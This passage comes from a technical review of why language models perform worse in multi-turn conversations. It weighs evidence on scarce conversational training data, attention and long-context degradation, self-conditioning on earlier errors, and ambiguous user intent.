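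If rating single replies causes the failures, a model should do better in conversation before preference training than after it. If the cause is too little conversation in the training data, the weakness should already be there after supervised fine-tuning, and adding conversations at either stage should reduce it, even if the objective still scores one reply at a time.

### How much conversation models see

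Conversation is rare in pretraining text. In *BeyondWeb*, Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label 10,000 random samples from RedPajama, a public collection of mostly web text, and fewer than 2.7% were labeled conversational. They got a similar figure, 3.67%, using the classifier from *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), which sorts web pages into 24 formats. They counted transcripts, customer support pages, FAQs, and Q&A forums as conversation. Few of these pages are likely to show someone working through a task with a helper, since a transcript may be a speech and a troubleshooting guide counts as customer support. But the count also leaves out comment sections and discussion sites such as Reddit.

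Even a small share of pretraining text can contain a lot of conversation. If 2.7% of a ten-trillion-token corpus were conversational, that would be 270 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Maini and colleagues also trained small models on 20 billion tokens each and varied the share of conversation. Raising it from 3.67% to 20% increased average accuracy on standard benchmarks from 43.2% to 44.0%, and raising it to 50% added only another 0.1 points. Those benchmarks don't involve holding a conversation, so the experiment can't rule out a larger benefit to conversational ability.

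The share of multi-turn examples in SFT data varies between collections. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) labelled every example in two widely used public collections. The one behind Tulu 3, a family of open assistants, has about 940,000 examples, of which 95% are single-turn, and contains almost no multi-turn maths. SmolTalk, with about 1.1 million examples, is 70% multi-turn and includes conversations about maths and code. When the first message in these conversations is ambiguous, later turns tend to clarify it, so a model trained on them has at least some examples of this to learn from. The researchers trained the same models on each collection, which could have been a good test of the data explanation, but they scored the models on single-prompt benchmarks.

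The SFT data for Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, are also mostly single-turn. One exception is a set of 200,000 simulated tool-use examples. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that 42.3% of these are multi-turn, or about 85,000 conversations in a mixture built from 2.15 million prompts.

Developers could train on more conversations than they do. *ReSURE* (2025) lists UltraChat, with 1.5 million conversations generated by ChatGPT, and WildChat, with a million real ones. But WildChat's conversations average only about two and a half turns, and UltraChat's users are simulated. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of the field, calls collecting good multi-turn data at scale an open problem.

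Preference data also contain little conversation. Olmo 3's developers made 10,000 multi-turn prompts for this stage, just under 4% of the 259,922 total. They had a language model write follow-up requests for half of these, and put related questions or paraphrases before the original prompt for the other half. Each preference pair compares only two final replies to the same conversation, so adding more of this data would not remove the incentive to guess.

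The available evidence on UltraFeedback, the dataset in which Shaikh and colleagues found fewer questions among preferred replies, covers the type of request but not the number of turns. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found that 49% of UltraFeedback's prompts ask for information. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning, which tend to involve more back-and-forth, each make up only 2% to 6% of the general-purpose preference datasets in the study. A language model also rated more than 75% of UltraFeedback's prompts as good or excellent. This gives some support to Herlihy and colleagues' suspicion that preference data contain too many well-specified requests, although the rating covers a prompt's general quality, not whether it omits something the assistant needs.

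### Learning from only one side of the conversation

Even when SFT data include conversations, models usually learn to produce only the assistant's side. In pretraining, a model learns to predict every token. In SFT, developers usually minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to token $x_t$ after reading everything before it. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens in the assistant's replies and 0 for all others. The model reads the user's messages, but it gets no penalty for failing to predict them. In a single-turn example, there isn't even a second user message to read. SFT therefore gives a model little direct reason to learn how people respond to what it writes.

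Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, looked for signs of this gap in 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They had each model answer a benchmark problem, then added the marker that opens a user's turn and had the same model write the user's next message. Another language model judged whether that message was a genuine follow-up, one that reacted to something specific in the conversation. The judge model's verdicts matched those of human annotators 90.5% of the time.

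When the models always chose the most likely next token, genuine follow-ups were rare. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 41.6% for the smallest model to 96.8% for the largest, but none of the eight models wrote genuine follow-ups more than 1% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered a question about how many opponents John lost to if he arm-wrestled 20 people and beat 80% of them, then repeated the question as the user's next message. Such repetition made up 78.5% of the Qwen3.5 outputs that Shekkizhar and colleagues classified. OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly repeated the assistant's answer instead.

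A low rate is partly to be expected, because a correct answer to a maths problem leaves a real user with little to say. The user might send a new problem next, which the judge did not count as a follow-up. But the models rarely wrote new problems either (about 1% of outputs), and a satisfied user would not copy out the old one. The models did better when there was more to react to. When the researchers cut off the end of each maths answer, the rate rose from 1% to 55% for GLM-4.7, though it stayed at zero for Qwen3.5-27B. Allowing more randomness in the output also helped some models, raising Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 0% to 22% on the maths problems. So at least some of these models can write a plausible user reply, but it is seldom their most likely output.

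Shekkizhar and colleagues expanded 200 maths problems into about 5,000 multi-turn examples and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on them, with the loss still limited to the assistant's turns. The rate of follow-ups rose from 1% to 48% on a test of instruction following and from 36.7% to 54.4% in real health conversations. A model can therefore learn about users' replies even with an assistant-only loss, as long as the training data contain such replies. The researchers conclude that the make-up of the training data partly causes the low rates.

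A control model trained on the same amount of single-turn data would make that conclusion firmer, because almost any further training might have broken Qwen's habit of repeating the question. The training also lowered the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 62.9% to 40.3%. Writing a believable user message is a different skill from being a good assistant, and the study did not test whether models that write more follow-ups also ask better questions or combine details more reliably.

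### TurnWise, a test with matched single prompts

Graf and colleagues measured the assistant's own replies. Their benchmark, TurnWiseEval, uses instructions from AlpacaEval, an established single-turn test, and adds a conversation before each one. In one example, the user asks for memorable game-winning plays in sport, gets an answer, and then asks the assistant to describe, as a sports commentator, the winning play in the final seconds of a championship game. The matching single-turn test contains only the last request. Conversations have up to eight user turns, and every request makes sense without the others.

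GPT-4.1 judges the final replies in two ways. For the absolute score, it compares the tested model's reply in the conversation with an older GPT-4 model's reply to the single prompt. The score is the tested model's win percentage, adjusted for length. AlpacaEval scores the tested model's single-turn reply against the same GPT-4 reply, so the multi-turn gap is the absolute score minus the AlpacaEval score. For the self-comparison, GPT-4.1 compares the tested model's reply in the conversation with the same model's reply to the single prompt. A score of 50% means the conversation made no difference, and a lower score means the judge preferred the single-turn reply more often.

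| Model | In conversation | Single prompt | Gap | Self-comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 82.1 | 83.5 | −1.3 | 47.6 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 83.5 | 88.5 | −5.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 67.7 | 69.6 | −1.9 | 48.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 48.9 | 49.7 | −0.8 | 53.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 52.4 | 60.1 | −7.7 | 34.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 36.8 | 42.2 | −5.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.7 | 16.3 | +2.4 | 40.2 |

GPT-5.2 and the two Qwen models did almost as well in conversation as on single prompts, and Qwen 3 8B's self-comparison score of 53.2 suggests that the earlier turns may have helped it. GPT-5 Chat had the best single-prompt score but lost five points in conversation, and the larger Olmo model had a wider gap than the smaller one. Models therefore don't inevitably do worse in conversation, but general ability doesn't remove the gap. It is harder to say whether training data explain these differences, because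 OpenAI and the makers of Qwen do not publish their training data.

The two measures sometimes disagree. Llama 3.1 8B did better in conversation on the absolute score but worse in the self-comparison. Reply length may be one reason, because language-model judges tend to prefer longer replies and only the absolute score adjusts for length. If a model writes shorter replies mid-conversation, its self-comparison score could fall without its answers getting worse.

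TurnWiseEval rules out some other causes. GPT-4 wrote the earlier assistant replies in every conversation, so a tested model's own mistakes in earlier turns cannot explain its gap. When Graf and colleagues replaced those replies with ones from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the scores of six versions of Olmo 3 changed by at most two points. The conversations also have at most about 4,700 tokens, so a model does not need to handle very long inputs.

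### Adding 10,000 conversations

To test the data explanation directly, Graf and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B on extra conversations. They took a real user's prompt from WildChat and had GPT-4.1 write either paraphrases of it or related questions. These served as the user's earlier messages, and the original prompt came last. Stronger models wrote the assistant's replies. The team used the conversations either for further SFT or as extra preference data for DPO, where each pair contrasted a strong model's reply with a weak model's. Some runs also included "self-talk", in which a language model played the user.

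| Training of Olmo 3 7B | In conversation | Single prompt | Gap | Self-comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.0 | 23.9 | −13.9 | 30.1 |
| SFT, with 10,000 added conversations | 24.1 | 25.1 | −1.0 | 42.9 |
| SFT, then single-turn DPO | 37.4 | 42.8 | −5.4 | 35.0 |
| SFT, then DPO with 10,000 added conversations | 39.1 | 43.8 | −4.7 | 41.2 |
| SFT, then DPO with 20,000 added, including self-talk | 43.4 | 44.7 | −1.3 | 44.2 |

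At the SFT stage, adding 10,000 conversations almost closed the gap. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 66.7 to 61.4, and its score for following instructions from 81.3 to 76.7. Graf and colleagues suspect that SFT depends more heavily than DPO does on the quality of the replies it imitates. At the DPO stage, the same number of conversations, less than 5% of the preference data, barely changed the gap but raised the self-comparison by about six points and hardly lowered the other test scores. Bringing the gap close to zero at this stage took 20,000 conversations.

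These results fit the idea that Olmo 3 was trained on too little conversation. But the new data also differed from the old in content. They came from ordinary chat, whereas about half the prompts in Olmo's SFT mixture are maths, programming, logic or other reasoning problems, and only 14% come from WildChat, so Olmo may have needed more chat data of any length.

### How much of the gain needs more than one turn

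Graf and colleagues checked this by shortening each of their extra examples to a maximum number of user turns and retraining. For this test, the extra examples were a mix of 10,000 TurnWise and self-talk conversations.

| Longest added example | Gap, SFT | Self-comparison, SFT | Gap, DPO | Self-comparison, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | −13.9 | 30.1 | −5.4 | 35.0 |
| 1 turn | −8.6 | 40.2 | −11.5 | 38.9 |
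| 2 turns | −2.0 | 43.5 | −7.7 | 41.6 |
| 4 turns | −4.0 | 41.8 | −5.7 | 42.9 |
| 8 turns | −4.9 | 41.9 | −6.2 | 40.9 |

In SFT, training on full conversations raised the self-comparison score by 11.8 points, from 30.1 to 41.9. Training on single exchanges, which have no second turn, raised it by 10.1 points, or 86% as much. On the gap measure, single exchanges produced 59% of the improvement. Extra chat data therefore accounts for most of the gain, though not all of it, as Graf and colleagues correctly note. A shortage of multi-turn data specifically explains the rest.

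The DPO results support the data explanation more in one respect. Training on single exchanges raised Olmo's single-prompt score from 42.8 to 50.1 but its conversation score only from 37.4 to 38.6, so the gap roughly doubled. However, adding examples of up to eight turns left the gap at −6.2, no better than adding nothing.

Longer conversations were not clearly better than short ones at either stage, and two turns did about as well as eight. Each score comes from one run, so differences of a point or two mean little. Still, there is no sign that models need many long conversations to do well on this test.

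### What single-turn DPO did to the gap

One comparison in the TurnWise experiments counts against the simplest version of the preference-training account, which holds that rewarding single replies makes models bad at conversation. Before any preference training, Olmo 3 had a gap of −13.9 and a self-comparison score of 30.1. DPO on single-turn data alone narrowed the gap to −5.4 and raised the score to 35.0, whereas the account predicts that the gap would widen. The model with no preference training performed worst of all.

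Preference training could still discourage questions. TurnWiseEval gives the assistant no reason to ask anything, so the decline in follow-up questions that Shaikh and colleagues measured could occur alongside a narrower gap. Olmo's preference data also differ from the human ratings in the incentive argument. In many pairs, a large model's reply was automatically labelled better than a small model's, and a language model judged other pairs. DPO on such pairs may mostly improve replies in general, whereas training on ratings from people who favour complete-looking answers might have a different effect. The comparison does show that a large multi-turn weakness can exist before preference training begins, and that training on single replies need not make it worse.

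*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separately tests whether conversation in preference data helps. The experiment started from Tulu 3's 8B model after SFT on the 95% single-turn collection, and trained it with DPO on 30,000 preference pairs. When the pairs came from multi-turn conversations instead of single prompts, the model scored 0.7 higher on the second question of MT-Bench, a test with two-turn problems. Single-turn benchmarks did not improve. *AIR* calls the benefit marginal. MT-Bench may understate it, because two turns leave little room for problems to build up, and because Graf and colleagues consider the benchmark close to saturated. Still, the data explanation would predict a clear gain for a model with so little conversation in its SFT data.

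### The kind of conversation that is missing

Every request behind the TurnWise results is complete on its own, so the model never has to combine details from different messages, as it does in the sharded test, or notice that a detail is missing. A model could score 50% in the self-comparison by ignoring the earlier turns. The benchmark therefore measures whether earlier conversation makes an ordinary reply worse, which is a milder problem than guessing too early or losing track of what the user said.

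The training conversations have the same limitation. Their earlier messages are paraphrases of the final request or separate questions on the same subject, so users rarely supply a detail that an earlier message left out. The self-talk data come closer, because some simulated users amend an instruction or ask for clarification, but in SFT the mixture that included self-talk did slightly worse than TurnWise conversations alone. If models lack examples of a particular kind of exchange, more conversations of other kinds may not help much. Some researchers now build datasets around specific problems, such as underspecified requests and conflicting memories. *Beyond Single-Turn* considers this change more important than increasing the number of dialogues.

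## The case that the limits lie in how the models process and produce text

Better ratings and more conversational data will help only if models can use a conversation well, and there are two further reasons they might not. They may use long inputs poorly and lose details as the conversation grows. They may also treat their own earlier replies as established, so that a wrong guess keeps shaping what they write later. Both are sometimes called "architectural" limits, but they lead to different predictions. If long inputs are the problem, performance should get worse as the number of tokens grows, whoever wrote them. If the problem is commitment to earlier output, failures should depend on what the model has already written, and they could start after a single reply.

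### Attention and position

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. Before producing a token, the model gives each earlier token $j$ a relevance score $s_j$ and converts the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}.$$

To process a token, the model scores the tokens in the conversation so far and takes an average of the information held at them, weighted by those scores. Many units, called attention heads, do this in parallel. Within each head the weights add up to 1, so each added token takes some weight from the others. If all scores were equal, a 100-token instruction would get half the attention in a 200-token conversation and 2.5% in a 4,000-token one. Trained models don't score tokens equally, and a token that scores 5 points higher than another gets about 148 times its weight. An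 instruction can therefore still get substantial weight in a long conversation, but the model has to distinguish it from more tokens.

Early work found that models' accuracy depends on where the key information sits in the input. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues moved the document that answered a question to different places among other documents, and separately had models look up a value in a long list. As *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) describes the results, accuracy was lowest when the key information was in the middle and higher when it was near the beginning or end. The neglect of middle turns in Laban and colleagues' summary task looks like the same effect. But later tests didn't always find this pattern. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally favoured the most recent text, and often did better with information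 in the middle than at the start. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tried 11 positions in a similar search task and found no notable difference between them.

### What longer inputs do to performance

Length has a better-documented effect than position. Chroma, which sells retrieval software and so has some interest in the result, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. It kept a question and the sentence that answered it the same, and varied only the amount of irrelevant text around them. Performance fell as the text grew, and fell faster when the question and the answer were less similar in meaning. Adding sentences that resembled the answer but were wrong, such as advice from a professor when the question was about a classmate, lowered performance further.

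In one of Chroma's tests, models answered 306 questions about past conversations, once from the full chat history of about 113,000 tokens and once from only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. Claude Sonnet 4, when asked how many days separated a gardening workshop from the planting of some tomato saplings, replied that the history didn't give the dates, though it did. Turning on reasoning raised scores on both versions but left a gap between them.

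In that comparison the model first has to find the relevant parts, so the loss could come from failing to find them. Du and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule this out. Across five models and tasks in maths, question answering and coding, performance dropped by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve everything they needed. Performance dropped by a similar amount when all the evidence came immediately before the question. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect held even when the padding was whitespace. This is the strongest evidence that length alone reduces performance. The drop was smaller when the model recited the evidence before solving the problem.

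Newer models still have the weakness, though it depends on the task. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on inputs from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Performance declined with length on state tracking (keeping up with something that changes through the text) and on learning patterns from the input. Models that scored similarly on simple recall scored differently on these tests. An assistant needs something close to state tracking when a user gives details in stages. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that several models, including leading closed ones, did well on inputs of 128,000 tokens, but their performance collapsed when the questions were made harder.

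*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) offers a reason for these uneven results. Five small open models had to look up a value surrounded by either neutral text or statements in the same format as the evidence. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 32,000 tokens of neutral text did not reduce accuracy, while a few sentences contradicting the evidence removed most of it. Over 126,473 trials, the share of attention that reached the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' loss, while input length explained 2% to 8%. None of the models had more than 3 billion parameters, and the result fits poorly with the whitespace finding, so it may not hold for large models or for harder tasks than lookup. If it does, even short conversations could be affected, because they can contain several of the assistant's discarded drafts, each a competing statement in the same format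 as the right answer.

### Drift from instructions during a dialogue

Most long-input studies use documents, but Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied dialogue in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave two copies of a chatbot different system prompts (instructions placed before the first message) and let them talk for eight rounds. At each round, they replaced the latest message with a test question and used a program to check whether the reply still obeyed the system prompt. For the instruction "Always reply in French", for example, the program estimated the probability that the reply was in French.

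In 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its own instructions and began to follow those given to its partner. GPT-3.5 also drifted from its instructions. The researchers then tracked how much attention one head in a smaller Llama 2 model paid to the system prompt. That share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. If the drop came only from attention spreading over a longer text, the share should have shrunk with every token. A new turn therefore had some effect besides adding length, perhaps because the other speaker's words were unlike what the model would have written.

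Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this shows only that drift and falling attention occur together. They also built a method that boosts attention to the system prompt. It gave a better trade-off between following the prompt and general performance than two alternatives, which suggests that attention is part of the cause. However, they tested models from 2023, and a standing instruction, such as which language to reply in, differs from a detail the user has just supplied.

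### Why length is a poor fit for the sharded results

Most conversations in the sharded test are short. Of the six tasks, only the summaries involve long inputs, and performance on the others can drop with just two turns. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), which applies the sharded test to questions about videos, the median final prompt was between 2,442 and 8,089 tokens, depending on the model, including 24 video frames and the whole dialogue. All 18 models still did worse than when they got all the details at once. Even in the third of conversations with the shortest earlier replies, the average drop was 11.6 percentage points. Chroma's inputs of 113,000 tokens are about 14 times as long as the longest of those median prompts.

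The summary task gives a second reason to doubt that length is the main cause. Its full prompt contains about twenty documents and runs to tens of thousands of tokens, so delivering the documents in stages adds relatively little length. If length were the main cause, models should lose less on this task than on others. Going by Laban and colleagues' published scores, the 13 models that attempted it lost an average of 40%, almost the same as the 39% average for all tasks.

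Neglect of early or middle messages can explain part of the loss, but apparently not all of it. Laban and colleagues tried adding a final user message that restated every detail. On the four right-or-wrong tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, so making the details recent and putting them together helped. But the model scored 90.9 when given the same details in a single prompt with no earlier conversation. The remaining 14-point gap must come from the earlier exchange, which was usually short.

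Length probably matters more in long working sessions. *FronTalk* (2026) tests models on building websites through conversation, where the history can easily pass 100,000 tokens. Cutting the history from 30,000 tokens to 10,000 raised one of Claude 4 Sonnet's scores from 42.0 to 47.8, but most of the gap to the single-turn score of 76.1 remained.

### When a model's guess becomes evidence

An assistant's reply at turn $t$ is a sample from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it:

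$$y_t \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid u_1, y_1, u_2, y_2, \dots, u_{t-1}, y_{t-1}, u_t),$$

where $u$ stands for the user's messages and $y$ for the model's replies. Markers in the input show who wrote what, but both kinds of text influence the prediction. In most of the text used for pretraining, that is sensible. When a travel writer describes an itinerary in Tbilisi, the writer knows which Georgia the article is about, and a reader can safely infer it. A model that has written the same itinerary on a guess has learned nothing about the user, yet the text in front of it looks the same.

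*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a theoretical study from DeepMind, calls the resulting error a self-delusion and illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert correctly learns that when the expert opens box 1, the prize is in box 1. The model then has to choose without being told where the prize is, and it picks box 1 at random. It treats this choice as if the expert had made it, so it assigns a probability of one to the prize being in box 1, although the true probability is still one half.

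The mistake is to update on the wrong quantity. Let $h$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the model's action and $o$ what it observes afterwards. Ordinary conditioning multiplies three factors:

$$P(h \mid a, o) \propto P(o \mid h, a)\,P(a \mid h)\,P(h).$$

The correct calculation uses only two of them:

$$P(h \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(o \mid h, a)\,P(h).$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an action that the model chose without access to $h$. Such an action carries no information about $h$, so the factor $P(a \mid h)$ must be removed. The model can still learn from the consequences of its action through $o$.

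In the Georgia example, 60% of users meant the country. Suppose that writers of travel plans have the right place in mind 95% of the time. If a model guesses the country and then treats its own plan as if such a writer had written it, its confidence rises from 60% to 97%. Suppose the user then mentions renting a car, which visitors to the American state are four times as likely to do. The probability that the user means the country should now be 27%, but a model that counted its own plan as evidence still puts it at 88% and keeps planning for the country. These numbers are invented, but they show how a model can miss a hint that should have changed its answer. A plain correction ("I meant the state") would outweigh the guess in either calculation, which fits Tack and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.5 lost only two points in maths when users explicitly revised details.

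The theory also predicts that the problem should not arise when the hidden fact is already visible as the model acts, because Ortega and colleagues show that the two calculations then agree. This corresponds to the concatenated setting, where models lost little. By the end of a sharded conversation, however, the user has stated everything too, and an ideal predictor would then drop its earlier guess. Self-delusion is enough to explain why a model grows too confident halfway through, but to explain a wrong final answer, we must also assume that real models give their own text more weight than an ideal predictor would.

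### Snowballing errors

There is evidence that the way models process and produce text limits them, at least within a single reply. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. These asked whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. Such questions are hard to answer without working through them step by step, but both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. They were often wrong, and then justified the wrong answer with a false claim. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677, which is prime, was not, and gave 13 and 745 as its factors.

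In fresh sessions, the researchers asked each model about the false claims it had made. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Apparently, an earlier word in the reply had committed the models to claims they could recognise as false. The correct answer to every one of these checks was "no", so a general lean towards "no" may have raised the figures. The very low accuracy on the original questions (17% for GPT-4) is also hard to interpret, because all the questions in each set had the same correct answer.

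Asking the models to think step by step sharply reduced errors, and both models then answered every senator question correctly. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim, because a mistake in the reasoning could also snowball. Zhang, Press and colleagues suggested training models to reason before answering, and training them on examples in which a wrong solution is followed by an admission of the error and a correct solution.

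Snowballing may get worse as models get larger. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measured how much more likely an unsupported claim was after another unsupported claim than after a supported one, in long factual answers from Qwen3 models. The ratio rose from 1.28 in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 2.85 in one with 8 billion. The ratios could partly reflect errors clustering on topics the model doesn't know. Limiting the comparison to answers that contained both kinds of claim lowered them to 1.08 and 1.71 but didn't remove the trend. Some parts of an answer may still be harder than others, so the figures don't fully isolate the effect of the earlier error.

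### How wrong starts could make a model unreliable

Commitment to early guesses would also account for the pattern of scores in the sharded test, where good runs stayed nearly as good as before while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Take an invented task on which half of a model's runs begin with a wrong assumption. Accuracy is 0.9 after a right start and 0.2 after a wrong one. The average is

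$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55,$$

well below the 0.9 the model would reach if it always started correctly. If the task gives partial credit, so that runs score about 90 or about 20 out of 100, aptitude remains 90 and unreliability is 70. The model can do the task as well as ever, but half the time it sets off in the wrong direction and rarely gets back. Some instructions will invite the same wrong assumption in nearly every run. Their best runs suffer as well, which would produce a modest fall in aptitude like the 16% that Laban and colleagues measured.

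The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because on right-or-wrong tasks any model that succeeds in about half of its ten runs gets an aptitude and an unreliability of 100, whatever caused the failures. A model that started perfectly and then left out a detail at random in the last turn would get the same scores.

An experiment with randomness gives the branching explanation some independent support. Laban and colleagues set GPT-4o to choose the most likely token every time, which still leaves slight variation between runs. Its unreliability fell to 2.8 in the full setting but stayed at about 30 in the sharded one, even with the simulated user's randomness at its minimum. They suggest that one different token in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation. The result shows that small early differences grow, but not that they grow because the model relies on its own earlier answers.

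### The running-sum experiment

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the effect of earlier errors directly. They gave models a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with only the new total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and every message is complete, so the model never has to guess what the user wants.

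Almost all the models got the first step right, but the share of runs without a mistake fell quickly. Even Qwen3-32B, the best performer in the main comparison, dropped below 50% within 15 turns. Some of this decline would happen even if accuracy at each turn stayed constant. If a model is right with probability $p$ at each turn, its chance of $t$ correct turns in a row is $p^t$, and at 99% accuracy this reaches one half after 69 turns. But when the researchers scored each update separately, regardless of whether the previous total was right, they found that this accuracy also fell, even though the updates hadn't become harder.

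Either the growing input or the accumulated errors could be responsible. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. Because the number of turns was fixed, any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

Both causes reduced accuracy. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals in the history rose. This is self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors when its input contains its own earlier errors.

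Larger models handled length better, and the largest tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. They still got worse as errors entered the history, and within the experiment this self-conditioning tended to increase with size. Sinha and colleagues suggest a link with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the input. Larger models are better at continuing patterns, which would include a pattern of wrong sums. This differs from the self-delusion in the two-box example, where the model draws a false conclusion about a hidden fact, because the running sum involves no hidden facts.

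The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have shifted the models from continuing the text towards getting the task right. Alternatively, the models may approach each turn afresh because the system deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. The researchers read the reasoning and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

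Simpler remedies were less effective. Gemma 3 models that were prompted, but not specially trained, to write out their steps still self-conditioned. Prompts to check the previous total helped Gemma at first, but the checks filled up its input and accuracy later collapsed. Showing the model only the most recent turns worked well for a running sum, where the last total contains everything needed, but in a sharded conversation it would delete the user's early details.

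### Errors in longer and less artificial tasks

The evidence from realistic tasks is less clear-cut than that from running sums. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three tests of AI agents and judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, with the agent repeating an earlier mistake. They concede that deciding which steps count as correct is subjective in such tasks.

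*LongDS-Bench* (2026) sorted the errors that models made in long data-analysis sessions. Problems specific to long interactions made up from 52% of failures (GPT-5.4) to 69% (Kimi K2.6). In the largest group, the current step was correct but built on an earlier wrong result. Failures to recall earlier information were less common. This suggests that the main source of trouble is the model's own earlier output rather than weak memory. But a carried-over error is not necessarily self-conditioning, because it can make later results wrong without making the model more likely to make new mistakes.

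Models can also recover from their mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered without help from 71.9% of their errors in runs that succeeded and 37.8% in runs that failed. After recovering once, they recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type. But agents often receive error messages from their tools, which gives them more evidence of their mistakes than a chat assistant has when its user doesn't point out a wrong assumption.

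### Whether "architectural" is the right word

Some of these limits come from the transformer's design. A transformer does a bounded amount of computation per token, so it can't reliably solve a problem that needs many successive steps if it has to answer "Yes" or "No" immediately. Zhang, Press and colleagues use this to explain why the first word was so often wrong. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, large models that had to answer immediately could not add more than about six numbers in a single turn, whereas GPT-5 with reasoning handled 2,176. Writing out the reasoning before answering largely avoids this problem.

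Self-conditioning is harder to attribute to architecture. Qwen3 with reasoning turned on is still a transformer and still receives its earlier answers as input. Sinha and colleagues describe their results as "not inherent properties of transformers" and expect that further training could change them. Even the ability to use long inputs depends on training. *LEAPS* found that models after post-training (everything that follows pretraining) often did worse than the base models they came from. The architecture lets earlier text influence later text, but training determines how much a model relies on each part of it. Learning to continue text is enough to make a model tend to build on whatever is already there, even if no rater prefers that.

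Reasoning training has not had the same success in the sharded test. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost 36% and 39% of their performance, about the same as the other models. Laban and colleagues point to the length of the reasoning models' replies, which were a third longer on average and so had room for more assumptions. The tasks also differ. In the running sum, a reasoning model can ignore its earlier answers and rebuild the total from the user's words alone. In a sharded conversation, it would have to rebuild a whole program or query this way after several turns of revising a draft, without being told that the draft began as a guess.

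## The case that users' messages leave the intent open

A model can do the wrong task even after reading the whole conversation, because the user's words can fit more than one request. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that this ambiguity is the root cause of the losses in the sharded test. In their view, the models can do the tasks but misread what users mean, and neither larger models nor better training can fix this alone.

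Liu and colleagues argue that people who send similar messages can mean different things. Someone who answers a draft with a new detail may be happy with the draft so far, or may have given up on it and be explaining the task again. Without information about this person's habits, a model goes with the reading that would suit most people, whom Liu and colleagues call the "average user".

They also describe early guessing as a rational response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalises evasive replies, so they agree with the preference-training account on that point. But they would clarify the user's messages before the model reads them rather than change the model's tendency to guess.

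### Inferring the request and carrying it out

Liu and colleagues split performance into two parts:

$$P_\theta(R \mid C_t) = \sum_{I} P_\theta(R \mid I)\, P_\theta(I \mid C_t).$$

Here $C_t$ is the conversation up to turn $t$, $R$ is a reply and $I$ is something the user might want. The inference factor, $P_\theta(I \mid C_t)$, is the probability the model gives to each possible request. The execution factor, $P_\theta(R \mid I)$, is the probability that the model would give this reply to a clear request for $I$. Suppose a model correctly infers 60% of requests, solves 95% of those, and never reaches the right answer after misreading a request. It will succeed 57% of the time, although its skill at the task is intact.

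The formula holds only if the rest of the conversation stops affecting the reply once the model has inferred an intent. Liu and colleagues assume that it does. A model that keeps relying on its earlier output would break this assumption, because it could infer the user's intent correctly and still repeat an error from an earlier draft.

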